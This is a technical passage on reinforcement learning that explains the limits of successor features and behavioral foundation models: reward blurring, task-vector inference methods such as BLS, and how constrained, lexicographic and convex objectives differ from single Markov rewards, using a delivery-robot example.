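This count slightly exaggerates the problem, because some different rewards rank all policies in the same order. The balance equations for occupancy measures, one per state, account for 10,000 of the 50,000 dimensions, but 256 is still only 0.64 per cent of the remaining 40,000. A more serious problem is that the count includes rewards that are random noise, which nobody wants. People want humanoids to walk at a certain speed or keep their pelvis at a certain height, and these rewards vary smoothly with quantities that the features probably track. The count shows only that any set of 256 features can represent a small fraction of possible rewards, not whether that fraction includes the ones people want.

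Ollivier notes that these results also cover forward-backward agents, because such agents project the reward onto a fixed set of functions. In *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting*, Cetin, Touati and Ollivier (2024) add that the restriction is most unnatural for far-sighted agents. When γ is close to 1, a policy's occupancy measure depends mainly on where the policy spends its time in the long run. A forward-backward agent has to approximate these long-run distributions for all its policies with the same d functions.

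### The best features for unknown tasks

Ollivier's main question in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* is which d features an agent should have if nobody knows what tasks it will get. The paper considers three models of the unknown task:

- random noise, independent in every state-action pair;
- a reward at one randomly chosen pair, which represents a goal to reach;
- rewards of random size and sign, scattered over a random number of pairs.

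None of these models favours smooth rewards over jagged ones.

The analysis also makes the strong assumption that the agent stays close to a reference policy π₀, such as the policy that collected its training data. The agent's objective includes a penalty for departing from π₀, equal to T times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between the two policies' action probabilities. Ollivier takes T to be large, so the agent improves only slightly on π₀, and the results hold up to errors of order 1/T².

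Under this assumption, the size of the improvement depends on the advantages of actions. An action's advantage is how much its value exceeds the average value of the actions π₀ would take in the same state. Ollivier proved that the loss from imperfect features is proportional to the squared error in the advantages. The best features are therefore the functions that produce the largest advantages for their size when used as rewards.

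For a deterministic environment, there is an explicit formula. Let P be the table of transition probabilities between state-action pairs under π₀, and let Δ = I − γP, where I is the identity matrix. This Δ is the Laplacian of π₀, and its inverse is

Δ⁻¹ = I + γP + γ²P² + …

which is the table of occupancy measures under π₀. The best features are the eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues of

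Δ⁻¹ + (Δ⁻¹)* − (1 − γ²)(Δ⁻¹)*Δ⁻¹

An eigenfunction is a function that the operator only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The star marks the adjoint, which exchanges the roles of earlier and later states. As γ approaches 1, the last term vanishes, leaving Δ⁻¹ + (Δ⁻¹)*. The answer is the same for all three models of the task. It differs in general from both the Laplacian eigenfunctions and the forward-backward features, but both are close to it. This may explain why they performed best in the earlier comparison by Touati, Rapin and Ollivier.

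A small example shows which rewards these features favour. Suppose the robot patrols a circular corridor of eight squares, numbered 0 to 7. At each step, π₀ chooses at random whether to stay put or move one square in either direction, with equal probability for all three. Any reward that depends only on position is a constant plus a sum of waves around the circle. As γ approaches 1, a wave that rises and falls once around the circle produces squared advantages 9.2 times its squared size. This ratio is 2 for a wave that rises and falls twice, 0.76 for three times, and 0.5 for one that alternates from square to square. If there is room for only two features of position, the best are therefore the two slowest waves, cos(45°x) and sin(45°x), where x is the square's number.

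If the fire exit is at square 0, with a reward of −1 there and 0 elsewhere, least squares returns the reward −¼ cos(45°x). This captures a quarter of the original reward's squared size, as the formula d/N predicts. The penalty shrinks to −0.25 at the exit and spreads to the harmless squares on either side, which get −0.18. The far side of the circle gets a bonus of +0.25, although its original reward is 0. Cetin and colleagues call this loss of spatial detail "reward blurring".

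The best features for a far-sighted agent thus preserve broad differences between regions and lose narrow strips, sharp edges and single forbidden spots. Many prohibitions concern sharp edges, such as the few centimetres that separate the platform from the track. The best features for a very short-sighted agent, with γ near 0, do the reverse, because it only needs to compare the rewards of actions in its present state.

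Ollivier says it is unclear how far the results extend beyond strong regularisation, and gives no algorithm for learning the features. The companion paper suggests that the best features can change a great deal without the penalty. It considers an agent that has a single feature and can reach any state and stay there, with γ close to 1 and tasks drawn from random noise or a smoother version of it. The best feature is then zero everywhere except at two states, so the agent goes to whichever of the two has the higher reward and ignores the reward everywhere else. Ollivier suggests training on a mixture of dense and sparse rewards to avoid such narrow features, but how well this works is an open question.

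### Combinations and nonlinear encodings

Weighted sums also fail when the value of one property depends on another. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda (2021), in *Successor Feature Representations*, tested this in a simulated building with four rooms, where the agent collects objects on its way to a goal. Each object is orange or blue and is a box or a triangle, and the features record each property separately. Suppose that someone wants orange boxes and blue triangles, worth 1 each, but not orange triangles or blue boxes, worth −1 each. In any weighted sum, the rewards for the two wanted kinds add up to

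w_orange + w_box + w_blue + w_triangle

and so do the rewards for the two unwanted kinds. If the four kinds are equally common, least squares sets the reward for every object to 0. The same addition ruled out the "same door" objective in the two-room world, where no Markov reward could help. In this case, four new features would be enough, one for each kind of object.

Reinke and Alameda-Pineda instead learn how much discounted time a policy spends at each combination of feature values, and then apply any reward to those combinations. They compared this method with successor features over sequences of 300 tasks, with known features and rewards of varying nonlinearity. The two performed about equally well when the best weighted sum of features missed the reward by 0.125 on average, but successor features earned less than half as much reward as the nonlinear method when the average miss was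 1.625. In another test, a simulated car had to keep certain preferred distances from three markers. A weight on a distance can only make the agent prefer to be nearer or further away, and successor features did worse than learning each task without any transfer.

This early work concerned agents that learn one task after another. A drawback of the nonlinear method is that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. The method also lost most of its advantage when the agents had to learn the features themselves, as today's pretrained agents do.

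A more recent approach keeps the task vector but changes how the agent computes it. Cetin and colleagues divide the vector into blocks, z₁, z₂ and so on, and let the features for each block depend on the blocks before it:

z₁ = E[ r(s) B₁(s) ], then z₂ = E[ r(s) B₂(s, z₁) ]

Cetin and colleagues call these auto-regressive features. In the circular corridor, z₁ might indicate that the important squares are near square 0, and B₂ could then distinguish the squares in that region. The rewards that an agent can represent exactly form a flat d-dimensional subspace with ordinary features, but a curved surface with auto-regressive ones, which may pass closer to the reward a person wants. Cetin and colleagues proved that two blocks are enough, in principle, to represent any rule for turning rewards into vectors.

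However, the surface still has only d dimensions, so many rewards must share a vector. Each vector still represents a Markov reward, so the mixture and equal-occupancy tests apply as before. Adding the vectors for two rewards no longer gives the vector for their sum, because the meaning of z₂ depends on z₁, so users would lose BFM-Zero's simple way of combining goals.

The practical gains were modest. On a simulated robot arm that had to reach exact positions, where fine detail should matter most, auto-regressive features raised the score by about 15 per cent, after a better way of learning from recorded data had already more than doubled it. On a standard set of locomotion tasks, the total score rose from 696 to 720, within the margin of error. Cetin and colleagues conclude that expressivity may not have been the main limitation in their environments, and suggest that limited exploration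 data or simple tasks could be responsible. Their tasks were mostly movements such as walking, running and flipping, so the results provide little evidence about rewards with a small but important exception, like the one for the fire exit.

### From a wrong reward to a wrong policy

A badly fitted reward does not always lead to bad behaviour. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, give a bound on the damage. Let r be the wanted reward and r̂ the fitted one, and let d_r and d_r̂ be the occupancy measures of the best policies for each. The loss from using the second policy is

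(d_r − d_r̂)·r = (d_r − d_r̂)·r̂ + (d_r̂ − d_r)·(r̂ − r)

The term (d_r − d_r̂)·r̂ can't be positive, because no policy beats the second one under r̂. Dropping it gives

loss ≤ (total difference between the occupancy measures) × (largest error in the reward)

The loss is therefore zero if the fitted reward is exact, or if the two policies spend their time in the same places, however wrong the fitted reward is. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda quote an older bound that multiplies the largest reward error by 2/(1 − γ) and has further terms for other errors. Two occupancy measures can't differ by more than 2/(1 − γ) in total, so the new bound is at least as tight.

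For example, suppose the circular corridor has a lift at square 1, beside the fire exit at square 0. The manager wants the robot to wait at the lift and not at the exit, so the manager sets a reward of 1 at the lift and −1 at the exit. The table compares this reward with two weighted sums of the features cos(45°x) and sin(45°x).

| Square | 0 (exit) | 1 (lift) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
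| Wanted reward | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Least squares, weights (−0.07, 0.18) | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| Weights (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 | −0.71 | 0 |

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot starts at square 4. The best policy reaches the lift in three steps and stays there for 7.29 units of discounted time, which gives a value of 7.29. The least-squares policy stops at square 3, where the fitted reward is highest, and receives no true reward. The two occupancy measures differ by 8.1 at square 3, 0.81 at square 2 and 7.29 at square 1, for a total of 16.2. Multiplying this total by the largest reward error, 0.93, gives a bound of about 15, roughly twice the actual loss of 7.29.

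The weights (0.71, 0.71) fit the wanted reward much worse and give the fire exit a reward of 0.71. But the fitted reward peaks at the lift, so the robot walks there from square 4 and stays, as it would under the best policy, and the loss is zero. The features can therefore express this task well enough. Least squares gave the wrong direction because it minimises the average error over all eight squares, while the robot's behaviour depends mostly on where the reward peaks.

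If the task changes so that the penalty at the fire exit is 10 and the robot starts at square 6, no task vector sends it to the lift by the long way, and only another feature would help. The robot should take the long way, through squares 5, 4, 3 and 2, because that has a value of 5.9, while the short way crosses the exit and has a value of −0.8. But every weighted sum of the two features is a single wave with one peak. If the peak is close enough to square 1 for the robot to stop there, the short way has at least as much reward in that sum as the long way at every step, so the robot crosses the fire exit. If the peak is anywhere else, the robot doesn't stay at the lift. Least squares, for example, puts the peak near square 4, where the robot stops and earns nothing.

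### When a good direction exists

These two kinds of failure are hard to tell apart in practice because both produce a low score. Tu and colleagues separate them in some cases by changing only the task vector. Their method, BLS ("beyond least squares"), starts from the least-squares vector and divides the sampled states into a high-reward group and a low-reward group. It then adjusts the weights 500 times, which takes about a second, to widen the gap between the two groups' fitted rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the least-squares fit. In the corridor, this would push the vector towards (0.71, 0.71).

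They tested it on OGBench, a set of simulated tasks in which a four-legged robot finds its way through mazes or a robot arm moves objects, with a reward only for reaching the goal. The table gives average success rates, in per cent, for five ways of learning features. HILP learns features so that the distance between two states' features reflects how hard it is to get from one state to the other, and ICVF learns features from passively recorded data.

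| Features | Body sensors: least squares | Body sensors: BLS | Camera images: least squares | Camera images: BLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 13.0 | 18.0 | 24.5 | 30.3 |
| ICVF | 25.8 | 28.3 | 23.2 | 23.3 |
| HILP | 31.1 | 39.1 | 33.4 | 39.4 |
| Forward-backward | 40.8 | 44.8 | 37.5 | 39.1 |
| TD-JEPA | 32.6 | 45.3 | 35.7 | 39.8 |

The average rose in every case, although by only 0.1 points for ICVF with camera images. The policies were the same in each pair of columns, so the improvement shows that better policies were available than those found by least squares.

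Tu and colleagues trained HILP agents for one medium-sized maze, varying the number of features the agents used from 25 to 1,000 and keeping the number of reward samples fixed.

| Number of features | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with least squares (per cent) | 70.9 | 74.3 | 59.2 | 25.3 | 9.2 | 22.0 |
| Success with BLS (per cent) | 84.7 | 87.7 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 79.6 | 82.7 |

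With 500 features, the agent succeeded 9.2 per cent of the time with one vector and 79.6 per cent with another. The features could therefore represent the task, and the low score came from a failure to infer a good vector. These results come from a single maze with three training runs per size, and at 1,000 features the BLS results varied widely between runs.

The humanoid agents that Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues released provide similar evidence. When Tu and colleagues specified 50 target poses through a reward and least squares, the agents reached 14.4 per cent of them. When they set the task vector directly from the target pose, with the shortcut z = B(g), the agents reached 50 per cent. BLS raised this to 51.6 per cent.

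BLS assumes that rewards which rank states alike lead to similar behaviour, which Tu and colleagues describe as an empirical observation without a guarantee. Exceptions are easy to find. If a nearby spot is worth 1 and a distant one 1.01, the robot should stay nearby. If the distant one is worth 100, the robot should go there, although the ranking is the same. The division into two groups also puts the fire exit with every ordinary stretch of corridor, since neither has a high reward. Only the link to the least-squares fit preserves any difference between them. The method therefore seems better suited to goals than to prohibitions.

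Success at moving two cubes was below 4 per cent for both methods with four of the five kinds of features. With the fifth, HILP, it rose from 2.8 to 25.6 per cent. A low score under both methods doesn't show that the features are at fault, because the agent may never have learned the necessary policy, or may have learned it without the search finding it.

### Correcting the vector by trial and error

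If the agent can practise, it can look for a better vector by acting and observing the true reward. Sikchi and colleagues obtained their gains this way, using two methods. ReLA trains a small network to predict the value of the part of the reward that the regression missed, then adjusts the vector to raise the total value. LoLA tries random variations of the vector for a fixed number of steps and moves towards those that earned more reward.

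ReLA's performance fell at first in one of the simulated environments. LoLA improved steadily, but it needs to restart from states the agent has already visited, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible with a real robot. Retraining the whole policy worked worse than either method. The humanoid agent lost its abilities within a few steps and did not recover quickly.

On OGBench, Tu and colleagues found no benefit from practice. After 20 practice episodes per task, average success was 20.8 per cent with ReLA and 27.7 per cent with LoLA, against 28.7 per cent for plain least squares and 35.1 per cent for BLS, which needs no practice. A likely reason is that the agent receives a reward only at the goal, so a few episodes may provide almost no information. Sikchi and colleagues had seen gains with LoLA within 20 episodes, but mostly on tasks where the reward changes gradually with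 the agent's movements. Practice also has a drawback for prohibitions, because an agent must incur a penalty to learn about it from experience.

To find out why the original vectors were poor, Sikchi and colleagues searched for new ones over three million training steps, using either the true reward or its least-squares reconstruction. The true reward consistently led to better policies, so projection error was part of the cause. But when they searched on the recorded data, even the reconstructed reward improved the policies somewhat. That reward lies inside the feature span, so no improvement would have been possible if pretraining had been exact. The pretrained policies were therefore imperfect even for tasks the features could represent.

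Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, trace part of this imperfection to the random task vectors that agents practise on. An agent's possible behaviours usually differ in only a few directions of the feature space, and in a space of many dimensions, a random vector is nearly at right angles to all of them. Every policy then scores about the same, and the agent can't learn which is better. Bendib and colleagues proved that the average variance in scores between policies is

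(λ₁ + … + λ_d)/d

where the λs measure how much the policies' successor features vary in each direction. Their sum is bounded, so the variance shrinks towards zero as d grows. Adding features, the obvious way to widen the span, can therefore make the practice less useful. Bendib and colleagues instead take the practice vectors from stretches of recorded behaviour, which improved performance on new tasks by 20 per cent on average. The agent then practises mainly what somebody has already recorded, and an objective that calls for unfamiliar behaviour may get little practice even if the features can represent it.

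## Limits, thresholds and strict priorities

Better features would not help the delivery robot with some ordinary instructions. For example, a manager might want it to earn as much as possible while keeping damage under a limit. The features can represent earnings and damage exactly, each as a Markov reward, but the difficulty comes from maximizing one while limiting the other.

Suppose that the robot can make each trip in one of two ways. A fast trip earns 10 and does 1 unit of harm, and a slow trip earns 4 and does none. If the robot goes fast with probability p, it earns 4 + 6p per trip on average and does p units of harm. (Discounting multiplies both by the same factor, so the example ignores it.) Skalse and Abate define several rules for turning such pairs of values into a ranking of policies:

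- A constrained objective sets a limit on one value. Policies that meet the limit rank above those that miss it, and the other value decides their order. Policies that miss the limit rank by how close they come to it.
- A threshold count sets a threshold for every value and ranks policies by how many they reach.
- A strict priority, or lexicographic objective, ranks policies by the most important value and uses the next one only to break ties.

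The usual model for limits is the constrained Markov decision process, an environment with one main reward and several other rewards, each with a limit on its expected total.

### A limit on average harm

If the manager allows at most 0.3 units of harm per trip on average, the robot should go fast as often as the limit permits, which is 30 per cent of the time. It then earns 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8 per trip. Going slow every time earns only 4, and going fast every time breaks the limit.

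An engineer writing this as a single reward would probably subtract a penalty λ for each unit of harm, which makes the average score 4 + (6 − λ)p. The robot then always goes fast if λ is below 6 and always goes slow if λ is above 6. If λ is exactly 6, every policy scores 4, including always going fast. The manager prefers a biased coin-flip between the two ways of travelling to either of them alone, so her ranking fails the mixture test and no other Markov reward does better.

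A reward can't express a count of thresholds met, for much the same reason. Suppose she wants average earnings of at least 5 and average harm of at most 0.3, and prefers policies that reach more of these thresholds. Policies with p between 1/6 and 0.3 reach both, and all others reach one. She is indifferent between always fast and always slow, but any reward that gives those two policies the same value also gives that value to every policy between them, including the ones she prefers.

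In this world, a reward can express strict priority for safety. Two policies with equal harm also have equal earnings, so earnings never break a tie and she would rank policies by harm alone. A reward of −1 for each fast trip gives that ranking.

### When several rewards reduce to one

Skalse and Abate proved a general result. Suppose that a ranking of policies depends only on their values under the rewards R₁, …, R_k. If any Markov reward gives that ranking, then so does some weighted sum

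w₁R₁ + … + w_kR_k

To see why, suppose that a reward R gives the ranking. Policies with the same values under all k rewards must tie, so they have the same value under R. All these values are linear functions of the occupancy measure, so any shift of time between state-action pairs that leaves the k totals unchanged also leaves the total for R unchanged. This holds for every shift that the balance equations allow, because the polytope of occupancy measures has room for a small version of each. A linear function that can change only when at least one of k other linear functions changes is a weighted sum of them, up to a constant. Similarly, if a shop's bill is linear in the contents of the basket and depends only on the numbers of apples and pears, it must consist of a price per apple and a price per pear.

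A constrained objective is not a weighted sum, because only harm matters on one side of the limit and only earnings matter on the other. With strict priority, any weight on the second reward would let a large gain there outweigh a small loss on the first, but with no weight on it, the second reward could not break ties. The exceptions are cases in which the combination has nothing to do:

| Objective | When one reward is enough | Which reward |
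|---|---|---|
| Constrained | Every policy meets the limit | The main reward |
| Constrained | No policy meets the limit | The limited reward |
| Constrained | Both rewards rank all policies alike | Either |
| Threshold count | All policies reach the same thresholds | 0 everywhere |
| Strict priority | Each lower reward ranks all policies like the top one, ranks them in reverse, or ties them all | The top reward |

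The fast and slow trips fall under the last row because the safest policies earn the least reward. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) places constrained problems in a larger class of objectives that no stationary reward can express.

### Turning the limit into a penalty

Anyone who has studied optimisation will object that Lagrange multipliers exist to turn limits into penalties. The method subtracts a penalty only for harm beyond the limit, and gives credit for harm below it:

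score = earnings − λ (harm − 0.3)

The procedure finds the highest-scoring policy for each λ, then looks for the λ at which that highest score is lowest.

| Penalty λ | Best policy for this penalty | Earnings | Harm | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Always fast | 10 | 1 | 6.5 |
| 6 | All tie | 4 to 10 | 0 to 1 | 5.8 |
| 7 | Always slow | 4 | 0 | 6.1 |

The lowest entry in the last column is 5.8, exactly what the best permitted policy earns. This agreement, called strong duality, holds for constrained reinforcement learning in general. The multiplier is also the rate at which earnings rise as the limit is loosened, so allowing another 0.1 units of harm would raise earnings by 0.6.

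But the right value doesn't determine the right policy. At λ = 6, going fast 30 per cent of the time scores the same as going fast on every trip, so a learning program could settle on either. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, a 2020 blog post, calls the mistake of expecting otherwise the "scalarization fallacy". A single reward always has a deterministic optimal policy. If every deterministic policy either breaks the limit or earns less than the constrained optimum, as in this example, then the wanted policy must tie with one of them at the best multiplier.

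Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) proved in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the best constrained policies are always optimal for the best multipliers (the weights on the constraints), though other policies may be optimal for those weights too. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and otherwise as much time as possible at a base between them. It can't stay at the base for two steps in a row. If it chooses at random between the two available moves, it spends exactly a third of its time in each of the three places. One set of weights makes all policies tie, and no set makes this random policy the only optimal one.

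The penalty does work when there is no tie. If the manager allows no harm at all, any penalty above 6 makes the robot go slow every time, as she wants.

An engineer might still choose a deterministic policy because, according to the blog post, randomising makes a system's decisions harder to explain and reproduce, and so harder to justify to customers. The post also cites a theorem that with n limits, some optimal policy randomises in at most n states, so it can be nearly deterministic. Requiring a fully deterministic policy can still lose a lot of value. The best one within the manager's limit earns 4 instead of 5.8, and in bad cases the gap can be as wide as that between the best policy and the worst. Deciding whether any deterministic policy meets a set of limits is also NP-hard. If randomising is allowed, the problem is a linear program, because occupancy measures obey linear equations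 and the limits are linear too.

### The same penalty in a different place

Suppose the engineer chooses a penalty of 7 to be safe, and the robot always goes slow. It then moves to a safer building with wider corridors, where only half of all fast trips do harm. A fast trip now scores 10 − 3.5 = 6.5 on average, which beats the 4 for a slow trip. The robot therefore goes fast every time and does an average of 0.5 units of harm per trip, well over the limit that it met in the first building. The right multiplier in the new building is 12, and the best permitted policy goes fast 60 per cent of the time.

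Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that the multipliers depend on the transition probabilities, which the designer usually doesn't know. This matters for the walking robots that Wang and colleagues built to use the same vector on any ground. A target walking speed means the same thing on grass as on tiles, but a fall penalty tuned on tiles may allow too many falls on grass.

The best policy can also depend on how often the agent is in each situation. Suppose fast trips do harm only when the corridor is busy. If half of all trips meet a busy corridor, the robot may go fast on 60 per cent of those trips, but if only 30 per cent do, it may go fast on all of them. With a single reward, there is always a policy that is best from every starting point, so what the robot should do in a busy corridor doesn't depend on how common busy corridors are.

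### Changing the vector while the agent runs

A pretrained agent is well suited to searching for a multiplier. If z_e is the task vector for earnings and z_h is the one for harm, then z_e − λz_h is the vector for the penalised reward, because the regression is linear. Each value of λ gives a direction, and the agent already has a policy for each. An engineer could therefore meet the manager's limit by having the robot choose at random between two vectors before each trip, using the vector for a penalty of 5 with probability 0.3 and the vector for a penalty of 7 otherwise.

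Calvo-Fullana and colleagues replace the coin with a multiplier, λ, that changes as the agent works. For the delivery robot, the rule could add 0.1 × (harm − 0.3) to λ after every trip. A fast trip then raises λ by 0.07, and a slow trip lowers it by 0.03. The robot goes fast while λ is below 6 and slow while λ is above 6. In the long run it makes three fast trips for every seven slow ones, since 3 × 0.07 = 7 × 0.03. They proved that under standard assumptions, long-run averages meet every limit with probability 1, and the main reward falls short of the best possible by an amount proportional to the step size. With the robot's step size of 0.1, the shortfall is at most about 0.02 per trip.

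The multiplier λ records how much harm the robot has done beyond its allowance. The manager's objective is therefore expressed as a rule for moving between directions. The rule also adapts to a new building, but the robot may exceed the limit while λ adjusts, and it must be able to measure harm as it works.

Training a single policy with a changing penalty is less reliable. In the blog post's simulation of one state and two actions, the policy kept swinging between its two extremes when it changed quickly and the multiplier changed slowly. It settled on the right mixture when the speeds were reversed. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar problem on an artificial constrained task and on a language-model task. A standard method that adjusts policy and penalty together repeatedly crossed the limit during training. The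 paper's proposed method never crossed it, but ended further from the best reward.

### Limits for agents with successor features

*Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes one of two systems that add limits directly to successor features. The system starts with stored policies from earlier tasks. Each new task has one list of weights for reward and another for safety. The system uses the stored successor features to predict how each old policy would do on both. From those predictions it estimates the multiplier that weighs safety against reward, without new training. The agent then takes the action with the highest combined score under any stored policy. In simulations, it entered unsafe states less often than agents that ignored the limit.

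Feng and colleagues also bound the loss from using old policies and an estimated multiplier. However, the bound applies to the combined score, and a policy can have a perfect combined score and still break the limit, as always going fast does when λ is 6.

In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) learn successor features together with separate weights for reward and cost. Their agent, SafeDSR, applies the multiplier only when it chooses an action, so a new penalty doesn't require relearning the long-run predictions from scratch. They tested it in a simulated building where the agent had to reach a goal while spending at most five steps in costly areas. With one room, SafeDSR succeeded in about 70 per cent of episodes, while the best rival methods succeeded in over 80 per cent. It succeeded in over 60 per cent of episodes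 with two rooms and over 30 per cent with three, more than any rival. The comparison favours SafeDSR, because Girstl and colleagues tuned it but ran most of the other methods with default settings.

They then changed the shape of the costly area. Refitting the reward and cost weights was enough for the agent to start avoiding the new area. In a harsher test, they swapped the costly and harmless areas, and the agent still found permitted routes. Further training of the full model helped if its features had been pretrained on positions from the whole building. Otherwise, it sometimes worsened performance, probably because the agent had avoided the old costly areas and had poor features for them. The tests used a flat world with four possible movements, and Girstl and colleagues say the approach is hard to scale to complex environments.

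### Average harm and harm in every run

A limit on expected harm allows the actual harm to vary widely. A robot that does no damage on 999 trips and 300 units on the next one averages 0.3 units per trip. Even under the 30 per cent policy, a robot that flips a biased coin before each trip does more than 3 units of harm in about 35 per cent of ten-trip runs.

If the manager means that no run of ten trips may ever do more than 3 units, the robot has to keep track of how much of that allowance is left. It can then make three fast trips followed by seven slow ones, which earns 58, the same average of 5.8 per trip, and never exceeds the limit. A rule based on the present trip alone cannot use the allowance and also guarantee that the robot stays within the limit.

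Sootla and colleagues (2022) put the remaining allowance into the state and made the reward minus infinity once the allowance falls below zero. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) contrasts this method, which aims for limits that hold in practically every run, with one that keeps a similar count but uses a bounded penalty. A pretrained agent could follow such a reward only if its states and features included the count and it had the information to update it. As the title of *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) implies, an agent that relies on running totals still needs reward signals after training, although a learned model of the rewards could supply them.

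An outright ban, such as the one on taking the stairs, needs no running total.

### How far a large weight goes

A single reward can often select the right policy for strict priorities, even though they look harder than limits. For example, the robot could also have a third option, to wait, which earns nothing and does no harm. If safety comes strictly first and earnings second, the best policy is to go slow every time, and any penalty above 6 selects it.

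A large enough penalty on harm enforces the strict priority in every finite problem. Such a problem has finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest gap in harm between the safest ones and the rest. If the penalty is larger than the greatest difference in earnings divided by this gap, no gain in earnings can make up for extra harm. The best policy therefore never needs to randomise. Shakerinava and colleagues show more generally that optimal policies under strict priorities keep many of the convenient properties of ordinary optimal policies that are lost under limits.

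The ranking of the other policies is still wrong, because no finite penalty lowers the break-even risk to zero. With a penalty of 1,000, a policy that goes fast once in 500 trips and slow otherwise scores about 2 per trip (4.012 − 2). Waiting forever scores only 0, even though strict priority for safety ranks it higher.

Many people would prefer the penalty here. Almost any movement by a real robot carries some risk, so a robot that puts safety strictly first should never leave its charging point. Wray and colleagues (2015) avoid this result by allowing some slack in each priority. But a fixed amount of permitted harm is a limit, so the robot may need to randomise again.

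Choosing the weight is also difficult because, as Skalse and Abate point out, it requires prior knowledge of the values that policies can achieve. If two routes differ in risk by one in a million, the penalty must be enormous. In an agent such as BFM-Zero, whose vectors always have length 16, weighting harm 1,000 times as heavily as earnings would leave earnings with a weight of 0.016. A small error in the predicted harm could then outweigh any difference in earnings.

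### Several rewards, each with a limit

Several rewards with a limit on each can express much more than one reward can. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) asks when a set of limits can admit every policy a person has named acceptable and exclude every policy they have named unacceptable. This is possible exactly when no unacceptable policy's occupancy measure is a mixture of the acceptable policies' occupancy measures. Each limit is a flat cut through the polytope of occupancy measures, and a single cut can exclude an unacceptable policy while keeping all the acceptable ones, so at most one limit per unacceptable policy is needed.

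The condition is stricter for a single reward with a single limit, where no mixture of acceptable policies may match a mixture of unacceptable ones. Deterministic policies are corners of the polytope, so none of them is a mixture of other points. Several limits can therefore separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from any set of unacceptable ones, as long as no acceptable policy shares its occupancy measure with an unacceptable one.

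Limits can express the instruction to use the same door in both rooms, which no Markov reward could. The discounted time that the agent spends using the right-hand door in room 1, minus the same quantity for room 2, is 0 for left-left, 0.53 for right-right, 5.26 for right-left and −4.74 for left-right. Requiring this difference to lie between −1 and 1 allows exactly the two policies that use the same door in both rooms. This takes two limits, one on a reward and one on its negative.

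For a pretrained agent, each of these rewards must also lie in the feature span. There could be very many limits, since the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states, and Miura gives no algorithm for finding them. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* compares 17 ways to state objectives and finds none that is both dominant in what it can express and easy to optimise.

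Limits also fail to exclude some random behavior. An agent that flips a fair coin in each room switches doors about half the time, but its occupancy measure is exactly halfway between those of left-left and right-right. It therefore satisfies every limit that both of them satisfy, and adding more limits cannot exclude it without also excluding at least one of these acceptable behaviors.

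## Variety, imitation and robustness

Limits are not the only objectives that can call for random behaviour. A manager might want her delivery robot to spread its time over the whole building, to work the way an experienced porter does, or to serve two clients so that neither does badly. Each of these objectives depends on how the robot divides its time, so it is a function of the occupancy measure d, but none is a weighted sum of the entries of d. A general utility is an objective of the form "maximise f(d)", where f is any function that gives each occupancy measure a number. A Markov reward is the special case f(d) = d·r. When f is concave, meaning that an average of two occupancy measures scores at least the average of their scores, the problem belongs to convex reinforcement learning. (The name comes from minimising −f, which is convex.)

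### Three general utilities

Multiplying d by 1 − γ makes its entries add up to 1, so that they become shares of discounted time. With d in this form, the manager's three wishes are:

variety = −Σ d(s, a) log d(s, a)

imitation = −Σ d(s, a) log [ d(s, a) / d_E(s, a) ]

robustness = the smallest of d·r₁, d·r₂, …, d·r_k

Variety is the entropy of the occupancy measure, which is largest when the agent divides its time equally among all state-action pairs. Imitation is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's occupancy measure and a demonstrator's, d_E, so it is 0 if they match and negative otherwise. Robustness is the lowest of the policy's values under k different rewards.

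In the world with one state and two actions, all three objectives favour random policies. In the table, the demonstrator goes left 30 per cent of the time, and there are two rewards, one that gives 1 for going left and one that gives 1 for going right.

| Share of time on left | Variety | Imitation | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −0.36 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.61 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 0.69 | −0.09 | 0.5 |
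| 100% | 0 | −1.20 | 0 |

In every column, some mixture scores higher than both deterministic policies, so all three objectives fail the mixture test. The objectives don't always require randomness, though. A robot can cover a room evenly by sweeping it in a zigzag, and it can copy a deterministic porter by acting deterministically.

*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that finding the most varied policy is a convex optimisation problem, because the balance equations for occupancy measures are linear and entropy is strictly concave. Imitation is also a convex problem. In a small, known environment, an engineer could therefore solve for the best occupancy measure directly and work out the policy from it. Pretrained agents work in environments far too large for this.

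### Reaching a point by changing direction

Every reward has a deterministic optimal policy, so no fixed reward can make a random policy the only optimal one. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy and colleagues therefore change the reward each round. Their algorithm computes the average occupancy measure of the policies so far and rewards each state-action pair according to how much f would rise if the average included a little more time there. It then finds the best policy for that reward and adds that policy's occupancy measure to the average.

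Suppose that f is minus the squared distance from the demonstrator who goes left 30 per cent of the time. The program rewards right in the first round. The average is then 0 per cent left, so the program rewards left in the second. The first ten rounds are right, left, right, right, left, right, right, left, right, right, so three of the ten are left. In general, with suitable learning algorithms, the gap to the best possible score shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of rounds. The result is a mixture of policies, so an agent that uses it has to pick one at random at the start of each run.

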